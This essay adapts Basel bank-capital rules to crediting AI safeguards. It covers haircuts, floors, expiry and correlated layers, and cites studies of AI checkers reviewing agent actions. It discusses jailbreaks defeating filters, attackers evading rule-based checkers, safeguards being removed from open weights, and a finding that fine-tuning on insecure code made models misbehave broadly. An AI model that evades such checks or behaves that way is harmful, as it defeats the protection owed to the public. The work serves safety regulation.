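Under the Basel rules, a pledge lowers a bank's capital requirement only if the pledge passes a set of yes-or-no tests. This design transfers to AI better than most because it needs no price history. Before giving credit for a safeguard, a regulator could require that it cover every way of reaching the model, that someone monitor it, and that the developer give notice before weakening it.

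The regulator should also confirm that the developer tested the version it is offering to customers. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, used AI models to check the proposed actions of AI agents. In 50 of 112 batches, the supplier of one of these checkers provided a different version from the one requested. In 36 of those batches, only one field in the record of each call showed the change. The regulator could require developers to keep such records.

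The evidence for a safeguard also needs eligibility rules. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer hire testers more skilled than the expected attackers, pay them well for breaking the safeguards and give them no shares in the company. The developer should not train its safeguards on the testers' requests, apart from the routine repairs it would make for any user. Otherwise a good result may show only that the filter has learned to block those testers' methods. These conditions make a test more credible, but it can still miss an attack that later works.

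A closed list is harder to apply to AI safeguards. The Basel list works because two AA-rated bonds of the same maturity behave much alike. Refusal training varies more between developers, as the US government's tests of DeepSeek and American models showed. A list might suit safeguards whose protection comes from their structure. For example, some defences against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI reads) keep outside data separate from the user's commands, while others only look for suspicious text. Trout and colleagues want insurers to price that difference. But the structural guarantee covers only one kind of attack.

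*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that specific rules for advanced AI may quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting mostly with broad principles and close oversight, then writing more detailed rules as knowledge improves. This favours general conditions, like those the Basel Committee sets for machinery and invoices, over a list of named safeguards. A list would also push developers towards the same few safeguards, so one new attack might defeat them all. However, applying principles requires expertise, so a regulator with few experts may find a list easier to enforce.

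### A fixed haircut and a floor

The figures in this example are an illustration, since nobody has measured the right haircut for an AI safeguard. Suppose a model without safeguards poses a risk of 100, and tests find that a safeguard removes 90% of it. The regulator applies a 30% haircut to the safeguard's value:

Credit = 90 × (1 − 0.30) = 63

Remaining risk = 100 − 63 = 37

Without the haircut, the remaining risk would be 10.

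Sampling error is too small to justify a 30% haircut. If a filter stops 900 of 1,000 test requests, its true block rate for similar requests is probably between 88% and 92%. The 30% has to allow for attacks the test did not include. A regulator would get the same 37 by assuming a 30% chance that the safeguard fails completely and a 70% chance that it works as measured, since 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37. The haircut therefore works like the abandoned *w* charge, which allowed for protection that turned out to be worthless, rather than like a haircut for price moves. A regulator today would have no better basis for choosing 0.30 than the Committee had for its 0.15.

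A fixed haircut also gives developers little reason to improve a safeguard that is already good. Raising the measured reduction from 90% to 99% cuts the risk that gets through by nine tenths, but the remaining risk after the haircut falls only from 37 to 30.7. If the regulator instead multiplied the risk that gets through by, say, three, the remaining risk would fall from 30 to 3. That rewards improvement far more, but it leaves almost no allowance for the safeguard failing completely.

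A floor avoids false precision near zero, where tests are least informative. The regulator might rule that no safeguard can bring the counted risk below 20, just as the simple approach generally gives secured loans a risk weight of at least 20%. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, which is a good reason to have some floor. Mehta also includes a small floor, so that a powerful model does not count as harmless merely because its developer keeps it in isolation. But a developer at the floor gets no credit for further work on safeguards. A floor of 20 would also have no effect alongside a 30% haircut, which always leaves a counted risk of at least 30.

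### Sudden failure and the square root of time

Basel haircuts are based on years of daily prices, and most of the daily changes were small. A misuse filter may work for months and then fail for every user on the day someone publishes a jailbreak. To be 95% confident that the chance of such a failure is below 1% a month, a regulator would need to observe about 300 months, or 25 years, without one. The system would have to stay unchanged throughout, but a developer may replace its model within months. Pooling several developers' records would shorten the wait only if their safeguards were comparable and did not fail together.

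Even with good data, the usual haircut standard, the 99th percentile of losses, would give odd results. If a safeguard either fails completely during the holding period or works as before, a 0.9% chance of failure gives a haircut of zero and a 1.1% chance gives a haircut of 100%. Expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes, rises only from 36% to 44%. It is the better measure to borrow, but a regulator still has to know the chance of failure to calculate it.

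Square-root scaling does not survive the change from small moves to sudden failure. Suppose a safeguard fails at random, on average once every 20 months, and only a test reveals the failure:

| Months since the last test | Chance that the safeguard has failed | One-month figure scaled by the square root of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 18.1% | 9.8% |
| 12 | 45.1% | 16.9% |

Basel's square-root-of-time rule raises haircuts too slowly for AI safeguards because it assumes that good and bad days partly cancel out. Attackers can keep using a published jailbreak until the developer repairs the safeguard, so its losses add up. A haircut that rises in proportion to time would fit better over short intervals. Calendar time is still a rough guide, since public release exposes a safeguard to thousands of new people at once, and a new model version may suddenly change how well it works.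 A regulator would therefore need new tests after major changes as well as at fixed intervals.

One idea worth keeping from the Basel formula is to add the time since the last valuation to the time the bank needs to act. Clymer and colleagues do something similar when they simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example figures, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, because attackers need time to finish their projects. The developer allows itself one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, so it acts in time. An attack that took only days would eliminate that margin, a problem they leave open.

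If a safeguard fails every 20 months, as assumed earlier, a developer that takes one month to discover and repair each failure has no working safeguard about 5% of the time. If it takes six months, the figure is 23%. A regulator can also check response time by running drills and examining past incidents. Basel doubles a bank's holding period after repeated margin disputes. A natural counterpart for AI safeguards would be a larger haircut for two quarters after a developer responds slowly to a serious jailbreak.

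None of this solves the problem of averages. A bank with thousands of secured loans can expect a few pledges to fail while the others hold, and its capital absorbs the losses. A regulator oversees only a handful of leading models, and one technique may defeat the safeguards on several of them. In the illustration, the remaining risk is 10 while the safeguard works and 100 once it fails, and 37 is only the average of the two. The regulator has to decide whether a period at 100 would be tolerable before relying on that average.

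### Early expiry and openly released weights

Basel's reduction for protection that ends early could help with hosted models, which run on the developer's own servers. The regulator would give each test result an expiry date and reduce the credit as that date approached. This method doesn't require price data, and it gives the developer a continuing reason to retest. But Basel's time limits suit loans that last for years, and a test result valid for one quarter would never meet the one-year minimum. A regulator might instead give full credit for 60 days, then reduce it to zero by day 90.

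Openly released weights are a harder case because anyone can download the model, run it without the developer's filters, and train it to behave differently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning models to write insecure code made them behave badly in many unrelated areas, despite their standard safety training.

Under the Basel rules, a protection provider must not be able to cancel its promise, and a bank must assume the shortest time the protection could last. With open weights, the person a safeguard is meant to stop can remove it immediately, so its guaranteed life is zero. The exposure has no end date, because the developer can't recall the copies. Under either rule, removable safeguards would earn no credit. Clymer and colleagues' safety case also covers only hosted models and assumes that no outsider is likely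 to be both able and willing to remove the safeguards.

Giving no credit is a sensible starting point for filters and refusal training on open models, but it is too harsh to apply to every safeguard. If the developer left dangerous material out of the training data, a user would have to supply the missing knowledge, which may take much more time and skill than removing refusals. A regulator could have a red team with full access to the model measure that effort, and give credit accordingly. If no safeguard received credit, developers of open models would have no regulatory reason to work on protections that are harder to remove.

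### Layers that fail together

If a regulator literally applied Basel's ban on protection that is closely correlated with the borrower, it would exclude most AI safeguards, because the same developer usually builds both the model and its filter. This is rather like a company pledging its own bonds as collateral. A narrower test would exclude a safeguard only if one fault or one attack could defeat both it and the model.

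The value of a second layer depends on the same question. In the illustration, one safeguard removes 90% of the risk and leaves 10 before any haircut. If an equally good second safeguard fails independently, it removes 90% of that 10 and leaves 1. If the two always fail together, the second adds nothing and 10 remains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

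Yang measured it for one kind of safeguard, using 560 agent actions that a good checker should block:

| Pair of checkers | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

If the two layers in the illustration overlapped as much as the two AI models did, about 5 of the 100 would remain. Pairing an AI model with the fixed rules worked much better, probably because the rules work differently. However, nobody adapted the actions to get past the checkers, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

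The experiment also shows how a regulator that tests each layer alone could give credit for an improvement that adds no protection. Adding more rules cut the rule layer's own misses from 13.9% to 11.1% (on a stricter definition of a miss), but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three AI checkers had let through.

Overlap may get worse as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which different AI models' errors became more correlated as their capabilities rose. Dung and Mai checked seven safety techniques against seven possible causes of failure. The three techniques easiest to adopt, including the standard method of training on human ratings, shared five of the seven causes. Their analysis rests on reasoning rather than experiments, and it concerns models that cause harm themselves more than people who misuse models.

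The result also depends on whether the regulator applies the 30% haircut before or after combining the layers. If it applies the haircut to each layer first, each leaves 37, so two supposedly independent layers leave 13.7 and five leave 0.7. If it tests the whole set and applies the haircut once, at least 30 remains however many layers the developer adds. The single haircut is safer because an unknown attack may get past every layer.

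### Partial recognition and developers' own estimates

A bank may count 60% of the protection from a credit derivative that doesn't cover restructuring. A regulator could similarly give partial credit to a filter that covers biological weapons but not cyberattacks. This works if the regulator credits protection against each harm separately, since a person trying to make a pathogen gains little from a filter's failure to cover cyberattacks.

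Within one kind of harm, partial credit is much less safe. A company doesn't usually choose how to default based on what its lender's derivative covers, but an attacker looks for routes that a safeguard misses. If a filter covers 60% of the routes to a biological weapon, an attacker may still succeed through the other 40%. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the developer to show that the model can't add serious risk through any other route, and they warn that this gets harder as the number of routes grows.

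Some safeguards refer a request to a person instead of blocking or allowing it. The credit for these safeguards depends on whether someone is available to review the referrals. In Yang's study, five conclusions reversed depending on whether a referral counted as a success or a miss, so a regulator would have to settle the definition before comparing developers' figures.

The Committee could stop banks from estimating their own haircuts under the standardised approach because it could use market prices to set standard ones. An AI regulator would have little evidence besides developers' own results, but it could still stop developers from deciding how much credit their safeguards receive. Developers would hand over their raw results, independent testers would run a common test, and the regulator would set the discount. The regulator would need to keep part of the common test secret and change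 it often, or developers would train their safeguards to pass it.

Mehta borrows a related idea from the output floor and proposes standard scoring tables, outside audits, and publication of the developer's own score beside the standard one. If a developer reveals too little for a precise score, the regulator uses the pessimistic end of the range of possible scores. In the paper's example, this raises the model's score for potential damage from 3.15 × 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts it in the strictest class. The rule gives developers a reason to disclose more without requiring the regulator to trust their estimates, though someone still has to judge how wide the range should be.

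| Basel design | Conditions for using it on AI safeguards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility tests before any credit | Tested version matches the one in use; skilled, independent testers; notice before any weakening | A safeguard can pass and still fail to a new attack |
| Closed list | Safeguards of one type perform alike | Goes out of date and encourages everyone to use the same defences |
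| Floor on remaining risk | Regulator accepts that no safeguard is certain | No reward for improvement beyond the floor |
| Fixed haircut | Some evidence on how often safeguards fail completely | No price history from which to set the figure |
| Scaling by time since the last test | Charge rises roughly in proportion to time; fresh test after major changes | The square root understates the risk of sudden failure |
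| Reduction for early expiry | Hosted model; time limits in days or weeks | Gives no credit for removable safeguards on open weights |
| Correlation rule | Tests of all layers together, with attackers who adapt | Shared blind spots may appear only after an attack |
| Partial recognition | Separate credit for each kind of harm | Attackers choose the route that the safeguard doesn't cover |
| Ban on developers' own estimates | Independent testers with deep access and a partly secret test | Developers hold most of the evidence |
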